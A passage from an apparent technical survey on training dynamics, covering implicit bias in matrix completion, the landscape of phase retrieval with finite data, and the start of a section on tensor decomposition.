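In the first row, the loss at each saddle gives the height of a plateau, and the curvature there, together with the initial scale, gives the plateau's approximate length. With two hidden units, the most negative curvature is −3 at the saddle at zero and −1 at the saddle that keeps the stronger mode. The weights therefore grow as e^(3t) when training leaves the first saddle and as e^t when it leaves the second.

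With three or more layers, the curvatures at the saddles on this path are no longer negative, so they don't give the rates. The order then depends more on the initial weights.

In the other two rows, training never comes near the saddle at 0.5, so the saddle's position and curvature don't affect the order. Whether training follows the sequence of saddles depends on the initial weights and the update rule, neither of which is part of the landscape. All three runs end at the same product, diag(3, 1), because the data determine every entry of M.

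## Which of many exact solutions training picks in matrix completion

When some entries of the target matrix are missing, many different products have the same zero loss. Training still ends at one of them, and which one matters because it determines the predictions for the missing entries, such as the ratings a film service doesn't yet have.

A narrow hidden layer would leave fewer exact solutions by limiting the rank. In this section the factors are as wide as the matrix, so the network can represent every completion.

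### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) tried to recover a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank two from 300 random measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, so many matrices fit the measurements exactly. They wrote the unknown matrix as X = UUᵀ, where U had all 50 columns, and trained U by gradient descent from a small initialization. This recovered the original matrix well. Gradient descent on the entries of X itself also fitted the measurements, but its solution was far from the original matrix.

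The factorized solutions had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Minimizing the nuclear norm is a standard convex method for finding low-rank matrices. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on the factors converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm as the step size and the initial weights shrink to zero.

They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, starting from a multiple of the identity. A small case shows why. Suppose the unknown matrix is diag(x, y) and the only measurement is 2x + y = 2. Gradient flow from diag(α, α) gives x = αe^(4s) and y = αe^(2s), where s starts at 0 and changes until the measurement fits. If α is small, s rises. If α = 1, s falls, because 2x + y starts at 3. Eliminating s gives y = √(αx), so a smaller α makes the final y smaller.

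| Initial scale α | x | y | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.781 | 1.390 |
| 0.01 | 0.951 | 0.098 | 1.049 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9995 | 0.0010 | 1.0005 |

The smallest possible value is 1, at diag(1, 0). From a small initialization, the entry that counts double in the measurement grows at twice the rate of the other, and a smaller initialization gives it more time to become much larger.

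The evidence for measurements that don't commute was numerical. Gunasekar and colleagues tested all 15 valid patterns of four known entries in a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix, with 10,000 sets of values for each, and discarded the cases with no valid completion. When the initial weights had norm 0.001 or less, most solutions had a nuclear norm close to the minimum. The preference for low nuclear norm was weaker when the initial weights had norm 1.

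They also used about 100,000 real film ratings from 943 users.

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Training the factors gave a solution whose nuclear norm was close to the smallest possible, and it predicted the held-out ratings slightly better than the minimum-norm solution did. The gap in norm could come from the finite initial scale and step size, so this result doesn't refute the conjecture. But it suggests that the trained solution has some useful property besides a small nuclear norm.

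### From small norm to low rank

Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the proof for commuting measurements to any number of layers. In their experiments on 100 × 100 matrices, adding layers changed the solution, which should not have happened if the nuclear norm also explained the general case. When few entries were known, networks with three or four layers recovered the rest more accurately than networks with two. The solutions had lower effective rank than the nuclear-norm minimizer but a larger nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues conjectured that no norm describes which solution training picks.

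They looked instead at the path training takes. In a balanced network with N layers, the rate of change of each singular value σ of the product contains the factor σ^(2 − 2/N) from the mode equation. Training therefore tends to fit the known entries with a few large singular values before the others have grown.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, turned this into an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning:

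1. Start with the zero matrix.
2. Find the rank-one change that lowers the loss fastest.
3. Add a tiny amount of it, then train the factors at this rank until they settle.
4. If the loss can still fall, return to step 2.

For two layers, gradient flow from infinitesimally small weights provably follows the same path as the rank-by-rank procedure, under assumptions that include a single fastest direction at each stage. This is saddle-to-saddle dynamics with missing data. The procedure stops at the first rank where it fits the known entries. That rank is often low but need not be the lowest possible, since finding the lowest is NP-hard in general. With three or more layers, the result depends much less on how small the initial weights are, so it is more likely to apply at the initialization scales people use.

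No general theorem yet shows that training favors low-rank solutions. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) presents this as an expectation based on the better-understood case of vectors, and tests it on 20 × 20 matrices of rank two.

### A two-by-two matrix with one entry missing

Low rank and small norm usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one training favours. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem where the two conflict. The matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is unknown.

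Its determinant is x·0 − 1·1 = −1 for every x, so its two singular values always multiply to 1. Neither can be zero, so every completion has rank two. But as x grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks.

| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.618 and 0.618 | 2.236 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.099 and 0.099 | 10.198 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.010 and 0.010 | 100.020 | 1.001 |

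The nuclear norm is √(x² + 4), so it is smallest at x = 0. Minimizing any other norm also keeps x within a bounded interval. The effective rank is a continuous version of the rank, computed from the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum. Lowering it towards 1 requires sending x to infinity.

The sign of the initial determinant can decide between the two. Under gradient flow in a balanced network, a singular value of the product slows as it approaches zero and never reaches it in finite time, so the product's determinant keeps its sign. If the determinant starts positive, training cannot reach a solution, because all solutions have determinant −1.

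It can still get arbitrarily close to zero loss. If the current product has rows (x, a) and (b, d), a positive determinant means xd > ab. At a loss of 0.005, each of a, b and d is within 0.1 of its target, so |x| must be larger than 0.9²/0.1 = 8.1. At a loss of 0.00005, |x| must be larger than 98, and if the loss goes to zero, |x| goes to infinity.

This case is common. Half of all ordinary random starts have a positive determinant, because changing the sign of one row of a random matrix changes the sign of its determinant. For two layers and a start at a small multiple of the identity, Razin and Cohen proved that the loss goes to zero, so x diverges. With balanced layers and a start at a small multiple of the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), x instead stays at exactly 0, and training ends at the smallest nuclear norm. Both starts can be arbitrarily close to the origin.

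With ordinary gradient descent, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, most clearly with three or more layers. Every run eventually left the predicted curve, but this happened later when the steps and initial weights were smaller.

The 2017 conjecture covers only cases where training converges, and training doesn't converge here. Setting the lower right entry to 0.1 removes this loophole. The determinant is then 0.1x − 1, so training that starts with a positive determinant can end only at x ≥ 10, where the nuclear norm is at least 10.1. The smallest possible nuclear norm is 2, at x = 0.1. The gap between the two norms depends on the known entries and shrinks as the lower right entry moves further from zero. Razin's thesis *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) extends the construction to matrices of any size.

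The counterexample of Li, Luo and Lyu uses similar numbers. In a 2 × 2 block with known entries 1, 100 and 100, filling the missing entry with 1 gives a nuclear norm of 200, while filling it with 10,000 gives rank one and a nuclear norm of 10,001. They placed this block inside a symmetric 4 × 4 problem, which doubles the norms to 400 and 20,002. Gradient flow from infinitesimal weights converges to the rank-one solution, whose norm is 20,002.

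The example disproves the conjecture about the limit of infinitesimal initial weights, but no practical run would behave like it. The two strongest directions at the start have strengths of about 100.5 and 99.5. By the previous section's estimate for nearly equal modes, separating them would take initial weights of about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the universal nuclear-norm conjecture is false, but notes that related recovery results hold when the measurements preserve the size of low-rank matrices. In those problems, low rank and small nuclear norm can both identify the true matrix.

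### Which entries are known, and which optimizer

The preference for low rank also depends on which entries are missing. Suppose both diagonal entries of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix are known to be 1 and the off-diagonal entry is missing. With X = UUᵀ, the loss depends only on the lengths of the two rows of U. Gradient flow therefore rescales each row without turning it, and the missing entry converges to the cosine of the angle between the initial rows. This can be anything from −1 to 1, and scaling down the initial weights doesn't change it.

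Every valid completion here has nuclear norm 2, so the nuclear-norm conjecture is true but doesn't predict which one training picks. A completion has rank one only if its missing entry is 1 or −1, and a random start almost never produces either value. The greedy account doesn't apply either, because two directions are tied for fastest. In Razin and Cohen's example, the known entries share rows and columns, so fitting one affects the others, whereas here nothing in the data connects the first row with the second.

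The choice of optimizer can also affect which completion training finds. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) points out that changing only the speed of gradient flow, for instance by normalizing the length of the gradient, leaves the path and its endpoint the same, so results about implicit bias carry over to the rescaled flow. Adam, however, rescales the update to each weight separately. Rotating the hidden units doesn't change the loss or the path of the product under gradient descent, but it changes how Adam rescales the updates, and so it can change which completion Adam finds. The paper compares optimizers by how well they recover the matrix at equal training loss.

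### One-way jumps to lower rank

Weight decay does rank the solutions, because some need larger weights than others. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs*, use the fact that the smallest total squared weight with which N layers can represent a matrix is

N(σ₁^(2/N) + σ₂^(2/N) + …),

where the σ's are its singular values. For two layers this is twice the nuclear norm. Training a wide two-layer network with weak weight decay therefore selects a solution close to the smallest nuclear norm, which is what the conjecture expected of small initialization. In the example of Razin and Cohen, this penalty is smallest at x = 0 for any number of layers, so weight decay pulls x back while the path from a positive determinant pushes it out.

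With three or more layers, the penalty creates local minima of different ranks. Chen and colleagues found all of these minima for a fully observed matrix. When entries are missing, some minima fit the known entries but have a higher rank than necessary, and gradient descent can get stuck at them.

Wang and Jacot proved that SGD on randomly drawn entries eventually leaves such minima if weight decay is sufficiently weak and the steps are sufficiently small. For every rank r ≥ 1, there is a region around the minima of rank r or less that training enters with probability 1 and then never leaves.

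The jump happens when, by chance, a long run of draws comes from only r columns of the matrix. Meanwhile, only weight decay acts on the other columns of the last layer, and they shrink almost to zero. They can't recover, because with three or more layers weight decay outweighs the gradient from the data on any mode that is weak enough.

SGD's sampling noise shrinks along with the gradient from the data. Models that treat SGD as gradient descent plus noise of constant size leave this out, so they wrongly allow jumps in both directions. In Ersoy and Wiesner's account of grokking, the network gains a mode through noise, which is the opposite of what this theorem allows. Their steps may have been too large for the theorem to apply, but the conflict is still a reason to doubt that SGD noise pushes the weights over a barrier the way heat would.

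If run long enough, SGD would reach rank one even when the true rank is higher, so training has to stop before the rank falls too low. Reaching a lower rank can also take extremely long, as Wang and Jacot acknowledge. In practice, most people shuffle the data and use each entry once per pass, which may rule out the sequence of draws needed to lower the rank.

The experiments use a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal, a known entry ε below the diagonal and a missing entry above it. The rank-one completion sets the missing entry to 1/ε. For small ε, gradient descent almost always ends at a rank-two solution in which that entry is small.

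- With ε = 0.25 and three layers, they ran SGD with strong weight decay (0.1) and large steps (0.2). The product dropped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Copies that they switched to weak decay and small steps before the drop failed to fill the gap correctly, and copies switched after it succeeded.
- With ε = 0.1, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.
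- With ε = 0.2, they alternated between strong and weak settings, and the jumps came during the strong phases.

These runs show that SGD can lower the rank and then keep it low, but they are weaker evidence that it jumps from one minimum to another. With the loss as the paper defines it, no rank-two critical point exists at ε = 0.25 and a weight decay of 0.1, so either the experiments scaled the penalty differently or the network wasn't at a minimum before the rank dropped. The experiments also required a search for a problem where gradient descent fails and SGD succeeds within a reasonable time.

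### Counting weights instead of following a path

Under the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the data also generalize well, so any reasonable way of finding one would do, and the path training takes may not matter much. The cleanest test is Guess & Check, which involves sampling random weights until a setting fits the data. This amounts to a single draw from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights given the data.

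In Bayesian theory, the learning coefficient λ measures this volume. The share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, so a smaller λ means more volume. Lakkapragada (2025) explains in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* that the posterior trades off loss against volume: with n data points, it favours regions where n times the loss plus λ log n is small. When all solutions have zero loss, only the λ log n term separates them.

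An ordinary statistical model with d independent parameters has λ = d/2. Neural networks have smaller coefficients, because many weight settings compute the same function. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the exact value for deep linear networks of any widths and any true rank. For 10 × 10 matrices, ten units in every hidden layer and no bias terms, the formula gives:

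| Rank of the matrix | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36.5 | 35 |
| 5 | 47 | 46 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The value 50 is half the number of matrix entries, the value λ would have if the products of random weight matrices were spread smoothly over all matrices. Lower values mean that the products concentrate near low-rank matrices, and extra layers increase this concentration. Extra width removes it; a two-layer network with 20 hidden units instead of ten has λ = 50 for every rank.

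Lakkapragada estimated the coefficient by sampling near trained weights, for two-layer networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units. The theory gives 100r − 0.5r², and the fitted curve included the terms 87.3r − 0.429r². The fitted curve has the right shape, but both numbers are about 13–14% too low. A similar error could go unnoticed where there is no exact formula to check the estimate.

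*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that width and depth have these opposite effects on Guess & Check. As a linear network gets wider, the entries of the product of its random weight matrices approach independent Gaussian variables. In the limit, fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix, so for any fixed tolerance on the training loss, Guess & Check does no better than ignoring the data.

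The product of many random layers is nearly rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one and the measurements preserve size well enough, almost every random draw of the weights that fits the data gives a product close to the true matrix. Unlike the theorem on width, this theorem rescales the random weights so that their product has norm 1. The bias toward rank one is also a weakness, because it would presumably be just as strong if the true matrix had rank three.

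The experiments used 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements, and each setting was repeated eight times. As a two-layer network became wider, Guess & Check got worse until it was no better than chance, while gradient descent from small weights did well at every width. When the network had five hidden units, Guess & Check moved closer to the level of gradient descent as layers were added, up to ten.

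The strongest guarantee for gradient descent that Alexander and colleagues could cite covers only two linear layers. It requires an initial variance below a constant times k^(−27/2), where k is the width. For k = 100, that factor is 10⁻²⁷. Their own experiments worked without such a small variance. They report that earlier experiments on nonlinear networks disagree about whether Guess & Check performs as well as gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues found it about as good, while Peleg and Hein found it worse, especially in wide networks.

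The two accounts also differ on the matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0). Near every solution, the three known entries can vary independently as the weights change, so the learning coefficient is 3/2 for every x. The probability of each x therefore depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn. With Gaussian weights, Guess & Check gives a finite x that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and very large values are rare because they need large weights. Gradient flow from a start with a positive determinant instead sends x to infinity as the loss falls to zero.

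## Phase retrieval

In matrix completion, some entries of the target are missing. In phase retrieval, no measurement is missing, but each one has lost its sign. There is an unknown vector x with n entries (the signal) and a list of known vectors z₁, …, z_m. The measurements are

yᵢ = (zᵢ·x)²,

and the task is to find x. Since x and −x give the same measurements, the overall sign is beyond recovery. Suppose x = (2, 1). Measuring along (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives 4 and 1, which fits (2, −1) just as well. A third measurement along (1, 1) gives 9 and rules out (2, −1), which would have given 1.

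The name comes from physics. X-rays oscillate too fast for a sensor to follow, so the sensor records their intensity and loses their phase. Crystallographers reconstruct a specimen from such intensities, and the same problem comes up in microscopy and astronomy. These applications use complex numbers, so each measurement loses an angle instead of a sign.

The usual loss is a fourth-degree polynomial in the estimate w:

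f(w) = (1/4m) Σ ((zᵢ·w)² − yᵢ)².

This is matrix sensing for xxᵀ with rank-one measurement matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ, for which restricted isometry fails. Liu, Wang and Wu (2024) point out in *The Local Landscape of Phase Retrieval Under Limited Samples* that f is also the training loss of a single neuron that squares its input, one of the simplest nonlinear networks.

### The landscape with unlimited data

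Let the zᵢ have independent standard Gaussian entries and let x have length 1. As m grows, f approaches its expected value

F(w) = ¼(3‖w‖⁴ − 2‖w‖² − 4(w·x)² + 3),

whose gradient is (3‖w‖² − 1)w − 2(w·x)x. Write q = w·x for the part of w along the signal, usually called the overlap, and b for the length of the rest. The gradient is zero when

3(‖w‖² − 1)q = 0 and (3‖w‖² − 1)b = 0.

If q is not zero, the first equation gives ‖w‖ = 1. The second then gives b = 0, so w is x or −x. The only other solutions have q = 0, with either w = 0 or ‖w‖² = 1/3.

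| Critical point | Loss | Curvature along the signal | Other curvatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 3/4 | −3 | −1 |
| w orthogonal to x, ‖w‖² = 1/3 | 2/3 | −2 | 2 along w, 0 elsewhere |
| w = x or −x | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The first row lists a local maximum, the second strict saddles, and the third the global minima, so the landscape is benign. The saddles form a ring of radius 0.577 around the signal's axis in three dimensions, while in two dimensions there are only two.

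Ordinary rank-one factorization has no such ring. With H = wwᵀ − xxᵀ, the phase retrieval loss F equals ½‖H‖² + ¼(‖w‖² − 1)². The first term is the ordinary factorization loss, whose only critical points are 0 and ±x. The second term penalizes estimates of the wrong length, so lengthening w from 0 to 0.577 lowers the loss even when w is orthogonal to x.

### One plateau on the way down

Under gradient flow on F, the two parts of w obey

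q' = 3(1 − ‖w‖²)q and b' = (1 − 3‖w‖²)b.

Subtracting one growth rate from the other shows that q/b grows at the rate 2, wherever w is. In n dimensions a random start has q/b of about 1/√n, so the signal part catches up with the rest at about t = ¼ ln n. For a start of length 1 the equations even have a closed solution. With R = (q₀/b₀)e^(2t),

q² = R² / (3 + R² − 2e^(−2t)) and b² = 1 / (3 + R² − 2e^(−2t)).

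The table follows two such starts, each with q₀ = 1/√n.

| Time | Overlap, n = 1,000 | Loss, n = 1,000 | Overlap, n = 1,000,000 | Loss, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.004 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

The loss first drops to about 2/3, its value on the ring, and stays there while the overlap grows as e^(2t), the rate given by the curvature of −2. Making the problem a thousand times larger only doubles the length of this plateau. With unlimited data, then, the list of critical points predicts the training curve very well.

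### How many measurements are enough

A real experiment has a finite m, so its loss only approximates F. In *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval*, Sun, Qu and Wright (2016) ran gradient descent with n = 100 and about 2,300 complex Gaussian measurements. They used 100 random starts on the same data, and every run found the signal.

To explain this, they proved that the landscape is benign with high probability once m exceeds a constant times n log³ n. At every point, either the gradient is large, some direction has clearly negative curvature, or a global minimum is nearby. They suspected that n log n measurements, or even a constant multiple of n, would be enough. For n = 1,000, log³ n is about 330, while log n is about 7.

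Cai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval*, reached n log n for real signals. Their proof divides space into three overlapping regions:

- More than about 53 degrees from the signal's axis, every critical point has negative curvature along x.
- Within 60 degrees of the axis, but not close to x or −x, there are no critical points.
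- Close to x or −x, the loss is strongly convex.

The first two parts need only a constant multiple of n measurements. The logarithm comes entirely from the third.

### The trouble with heavy tails

The landscape of F cannot be carried over to f by showing that the two are close everywhere, because f contains fourth powers of Gaussian variables. For a fixed w of length 1, the average of (zᵢ·w)⁴ is close to 3. But the estimate must hold for all w at once, including a w that points along one of the measurement vectors. Since ‖zᵢ‖² is about n, that single measurement adds about n²/m to the average. With n = 1,000 and m = 10,000, it adds about 100 to an average that should be close to 3.

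Cai and colleagues got around this in their 2022 proof. Their bound on the curvature along x is at risk only if an average of fourth powers is far too small, which is very unlikely. The average can be far too large, but that only makes the curvature more negative, which is what they want. They also have to bound the mixed terms from above, and for those they cut off the large values smoothly and treat the excess separately.

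Near the signal this way out is closed, as Liu and colleagues showed. The curvature of f at w in a direction u is the average of

(3(zᵢ·w)² − (zᵢ·x)²)(zᵢ·u)².

The curvature along u can be negative when u points along a measurement vector zᵢ that is nearly perpendicular to w but not to x. That measurement contributes about −(n/m)(zᵢ·x)² to the curvature. Among m Gaussian measurements, the largest such (zᵢ·x)² grows like log m, while the other measurements contribute a bounded positive amount. So if m grows more slowly than n log n, some direction has negative curvature once n is large enough, and the loss is not convex near the signal.

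At a typical fixed point near the signal, the curvature is negative only in extremely high dimensions. At points chosen to make the curvature as negative as possible, this happens in lower dimensions. With five measurements per dimension, Liu and colleagues found such points within a distance of 0.1 from the signal once the dimension passed 10,000.

This rules out one way of proving that fewer measurements suffice, but it doesn't imply that a spurious minimum exists, because a point with negative curvature need not be critical. Liu and colleagues also proved a weaker property that needs only slightly more than order n measurements. Outside a small ball around the signal, the downhill direction makes an acute angle with the direction to the signal, so descent keeps moving closer to the signal even though the surface is not convex.

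Another option is to change the loss. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *The Global Landscape of Phase Retrieval I*, compare magnitudes instead of squares, which replaces the fourth powers with second powers. To smooth out the kink in the absolute value, they use

(√(β‖w‖² + (zᵢ·w)²) − √(β‖w‖² + yᵢ))²

with a fixed β > 0. This loss has no spurious minima, and all its saddles are strict, once m exceeds a constant times n. No method could do with a lower order, since there are n unknowns. In their experiments, gradient descent on the new losses from random starts succeeded more often and converged faster than leading algorithms that compute a careful starting point first.

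The third option is to give the estimate more columns, as in matrix sensing. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval*, cite McRae's result that the original loss has a benign landscape with a constant multiple of n Gaussian measurements if w becomes a matrix with about log n columns. Their own theorem covers a model closer to an actual diffraction experiment. A random mask alters the signal, and one exposure records n intensities of the masked signal's Fourier transform. These n measurements share a mask, so they are not independent. Nobody had previously proved a global landscape theorem for this model.

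About log n masks are enough if the estimated factor has at least a constant times log⁵(2n) columns. With the constant set to 1, this number is smaller than n only when n exceeds about 500,000. For smaller n, the factor would have more columns than the n × n matrix it is meant to replace.

### Gradient descent from a random start

Even where these theorems apply, they give little information about how fast gradient descent converges. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*, calculate that general results on escaping saddles imply about n³ steps for phase retrieval, or a billion for n = 1,000. In their experiments with n from 100 to 1,000 and ten measurements per dimension, the error stayed nearly flat for a few tens of steps. It then shrank geometrically and reached five-digit accuracy within about 200 steps.

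They proved that plain gradient descent, with a small constant step size and a random start of about the right length, typically gets close to the signal in about log n steps and then needs about log(1/ε) more to reach accuracy ε. One can estimate the right length from the data, since the average of the yᵢ is close to ‖x‖².

The general results are so pessimistic because they use the worst curvature anywhere in the landscape, which is of order n and occurs where w lines up with a measurement vector. Chen and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays away from these places. For each measurement, they compare the real run with a hypothetical one that never uses that measurement. The hypothetical run can line up with the omitted vector only by chance, and the two runs stay extremely close together, so the real run can't line up with it either. The overlap and the remaining length then follow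 the equations for unlimited data almost exactly.

The theorem requires on the order of n log¹³ m measurements. For n = 1,000, log¹³ n is already about 80 billion, so the theorem explains why descent is fast but not why it needs so little data. Liu and colleagues mention experiments and a non-rigorous calculation by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, which suggest that 13.8 measurements per dimension may be enough for plain gradient descent on the original loss. To explain numbers like that, a theory has to work at a fixed ratio m/n, where the finite amount of data affects the landscape.

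### Counting critical points on average

At a fixed ratio nobody can list the critical points, since they depend on the random data, but one can calculate how many to expect. The tool is the Kac–Rice formula. For a random function g on a line, the expected number of critical points in an interval is the integral over θ of

p(θ) · E[ |g''(θ)| given that g'(θ) = 0 ],

where p(θ) is the probability density of g'(θ) at the value 0. The factor |g''| is there because a slope that changes quickly passes through zero within a short stretch of the line. The density p(θ) alone would give such a crossing too little weight.

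As a check, take g(θ) = cos(θ + φ) on a circle, with φ uniformly random. The density of the slope at zero is 1/π, the second derivative is ±1 where the slope is zero, and the circle has length 2π. The formula gives 2π · (1/π) · 1 = 2, which matches the function's one maximum and one minimum. In n dimensions, the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant replaces |g''|, and the count of minima includes only points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues.

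For large n, the expected number behaves like e^(nΣ), where Σ is a rate called the complexity. If Σ is negative, the expected number goes to zero, and so does the probability that even one such point exists, because that probability is at most the expected number.

A positive Σ is much weaker evidence. Suppose one data set in eⁿ has e²ⁿ minima and the others have none. The expected number of minima is then eⁿ, even though almost every data set has none.

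Earlier work applied the formula mostly to losses that are themselves Gaussian random functions, including those of some tensor problems. In 2020, Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli extended it to training losses, which are sums over data and generally not Gaussian. Two groups built on that extension in February 2026. *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2026) uses the reliable direction, where the rate is negative. It proves that, for a class of models with Gaussian inputs, all local minima share the same statistics, such as training and estimation errors, once the number of samples per dimension exceeds some constant. Previous general results needed on the order of n log n samples.

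They tested this on a robust form of regression in 200 dimensions, with 30 random starts for each data set. With enough data, all the starts led to the same minimum, but below a fairly sharp threshold in the amount of data, they led to very different ones. The theorem assumes a loss with bounded second derivatives, so it doesn't cover the quartic loss of phase retrieval.

### Minima that turn into saddles

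The other group took on phase retrieval directly. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, keep w at length 1 and use the loss

((zᵢ·w)² − (zᵢ·x)²)² / (a + (zᵢ·x)²)

for each measurement, with a = 0.01 in most of their calculations. The denominator turns the error into a relative one. It also removes the source of the trouble near the signal, because the second derivative with respect to zᵢ·w can no longer fall below −4.

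For a given overlap, the gradient and the Hessian depend on the data mainly through the pairs (zᵢ·w, zᵢ·x). Maillard and colleagues use this to reduce the Kac–Rice integral to an optimization over a few numbers that takes about a minute to solve on a laptop. The solution gives the complexity, the expected loss at the minima, the spectrum of their Hessians and the joint distribution of the pairs. The derivation is rigorous by the standards of theoretical physics, and they leave a full proof to later work.

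The count includes every critical point where at most a vanishing share of the Hessian's eigenvalues is negative and the loss doesn't decrease along the signal's direction. Every minimum meets these conditions, so the result is an upper bound on the number of minima. The second condition is essential because without it, the predicted number of points at zero overlap grows exponentially however much data there is, although a theorem shows that the spurious minima of this loss disappear at a finite ratio of samples to dimensions.

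The bound still allows some points that are not minima. A single negative eigenvalue makes a point a saddle, but it hardly changes the overall distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues, since there are hundreds of them in 512 dimensions. Maillard and colleagues therefore add a calculation from random matrix theory. As the amount of data grows, a single eigenvalue can separate from the rest and become negative. Its eigenvector then points partly towards the signal, though the loss may still rise in the signal's exact direction. This separation is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

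At zero overlap, where a random start in high dimensions lies, they predict the following changes as the number of measurements per dimension rises:

- At about 2.76, the minima with the highest loss become unstable towards the signal.
- At about 4.39, the instability reaches the minima with the lowest loss, so no stable ones remain.
- At about 7.49, the complexity falls below zero, and the formula itself excludes minima.

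Between the last two values, the count of minima is misleading. At a ratio of 6.5 the complexity is about 0.007, so the formula predicts that the number of minima grows exponentially with dimension, but the second calculation shows that they all have a direction in which the loss decreases. The predicted growth is also slow, since e^(0.007 × 512) is only about 36 in 512 dimensions.

### Simulations in 512 dimensions

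To test these predictions, Maillard and colleagues ran gradient descent in 512 dimensions, with between 1,000 and 2,400 runs for each setting. Ordinary runs would not have been a fair test, because early in training the Hessian temporarily has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points towards the signal. In infinitely many dimensions, the initial overlap with the signal is too small to grow large before this eigenvalue disappears, but in 512 dimensions a random start has an overlap of about 0.04, which can grow large before then.

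They therefore held the overlap fixed for the first 60,000 steps and then released the weights. This requires knowing the signal, so it can test the theory but can't be used to solve the problem. Without this constraint, gradient descent in 512 dimensions succeeds with less data than the thresholds suggest.

The runs that got stuck agreed closely with the theory. Their average loss lay inside the predicted band at overlaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, close to the value where the formula predicts the most minima. At zero overlap, with 3.5 and 4.5 measurements per dimension, the Hessian spectra also matched, including the tails. The one small deviation was that the simulations did not resolve a predicted spike at zero in the distribution of the second derivatives.

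The distribution of the pairs (zᵢ·w, zᵢ·x) is the most demanding test of the formula. For a random w orthogonal to the signal x, the two numbers would be independent. At the trapped points, w was still orthogonal to x, but the two numbers nearly agreed up to sign. With so few measurements, an estimate can fit most of the data while containing none of the signal. The plots of the predicted and observed distributions look the same.

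When gradient descent started at zero overlap, its success rate passed one half near the ratio at which minima of typical loss become unstable. An earlier study by Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota had put this transition at about 4.0. Gradient descent thus succeeds with roughly half as much data as it takes for the count of minima to drop to zero.

Descent can work well even when the count predicts exponentially many minima, for two reasons. Above 4.39, the points that the formula counts as minima are really saddles. Just below 4.39, the theory still predicts stable minima with low loss, but they are atypical, and descent apparently doesn't end up in them. Maillard and colleagues offer this second reason as a working hypothesis, since nobody knows how large a region of starting points leads to each minimum. A positive count is therefore a poor reason to expect training to fail.

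Theory and simulation don't fully agree even at zero overlap. Some runs were still trapped at 4.5 measurements per dimension, slightly above the point where the theory predicts no stable minima, probably because the finite dimension blurs the threshold. With a = 1 instead of 0.01, the predicted transition for typical minima is at 5.94, but in the simulations it was somewhere between 4.15 and 5.20. The more careful analysis by Bonnaire and colleagues gave about 5.55. The loss, spectra and pairs at the trapped points still matched the theory for a = 1.

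The mismatch is largest when training starts with some overlap, where descent succeeds with clearly less data than predicted. This is partly because even failed runs drift towards the signal before they get stuck, so they end among minima with a higher overlap than they started with. Correcting for this drift narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Maillard and colleagues again suspect the finite dimension, and also the use of averages, which rare data sets with enormous numbers of minima can distort. They expect that a calculation for typical data sets would lower the predicted thresholds and bring them closer to the simulations.

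## Tensor decomposition

Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering one hidden vector. Many statistical problems involve several hidden vectors, and one way to recover them is to decompose a tensor, an array of numbers with any number of indices. The number of indices is the tensor's order, so a matrix is a tensor of order two. A rank-one tensor is an outer product of vectors, so at order three its entry (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. Decomposing a tensor means writing it as a sum of rank-one tensors, called its components, and the tensor's rank is the smallest number of components needed.

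If reordering the indices doesn't change a tensor's entries, the tensor is symmetric and corresponds to a polynomial. A symmetric matrix gives a quadratic polynomial, and a symmetric tensor of order four gives one of degree four. Each component of the order-four tensor has the form λ(a·x)⁴, where a is a unit vector and λ is the component's strength.

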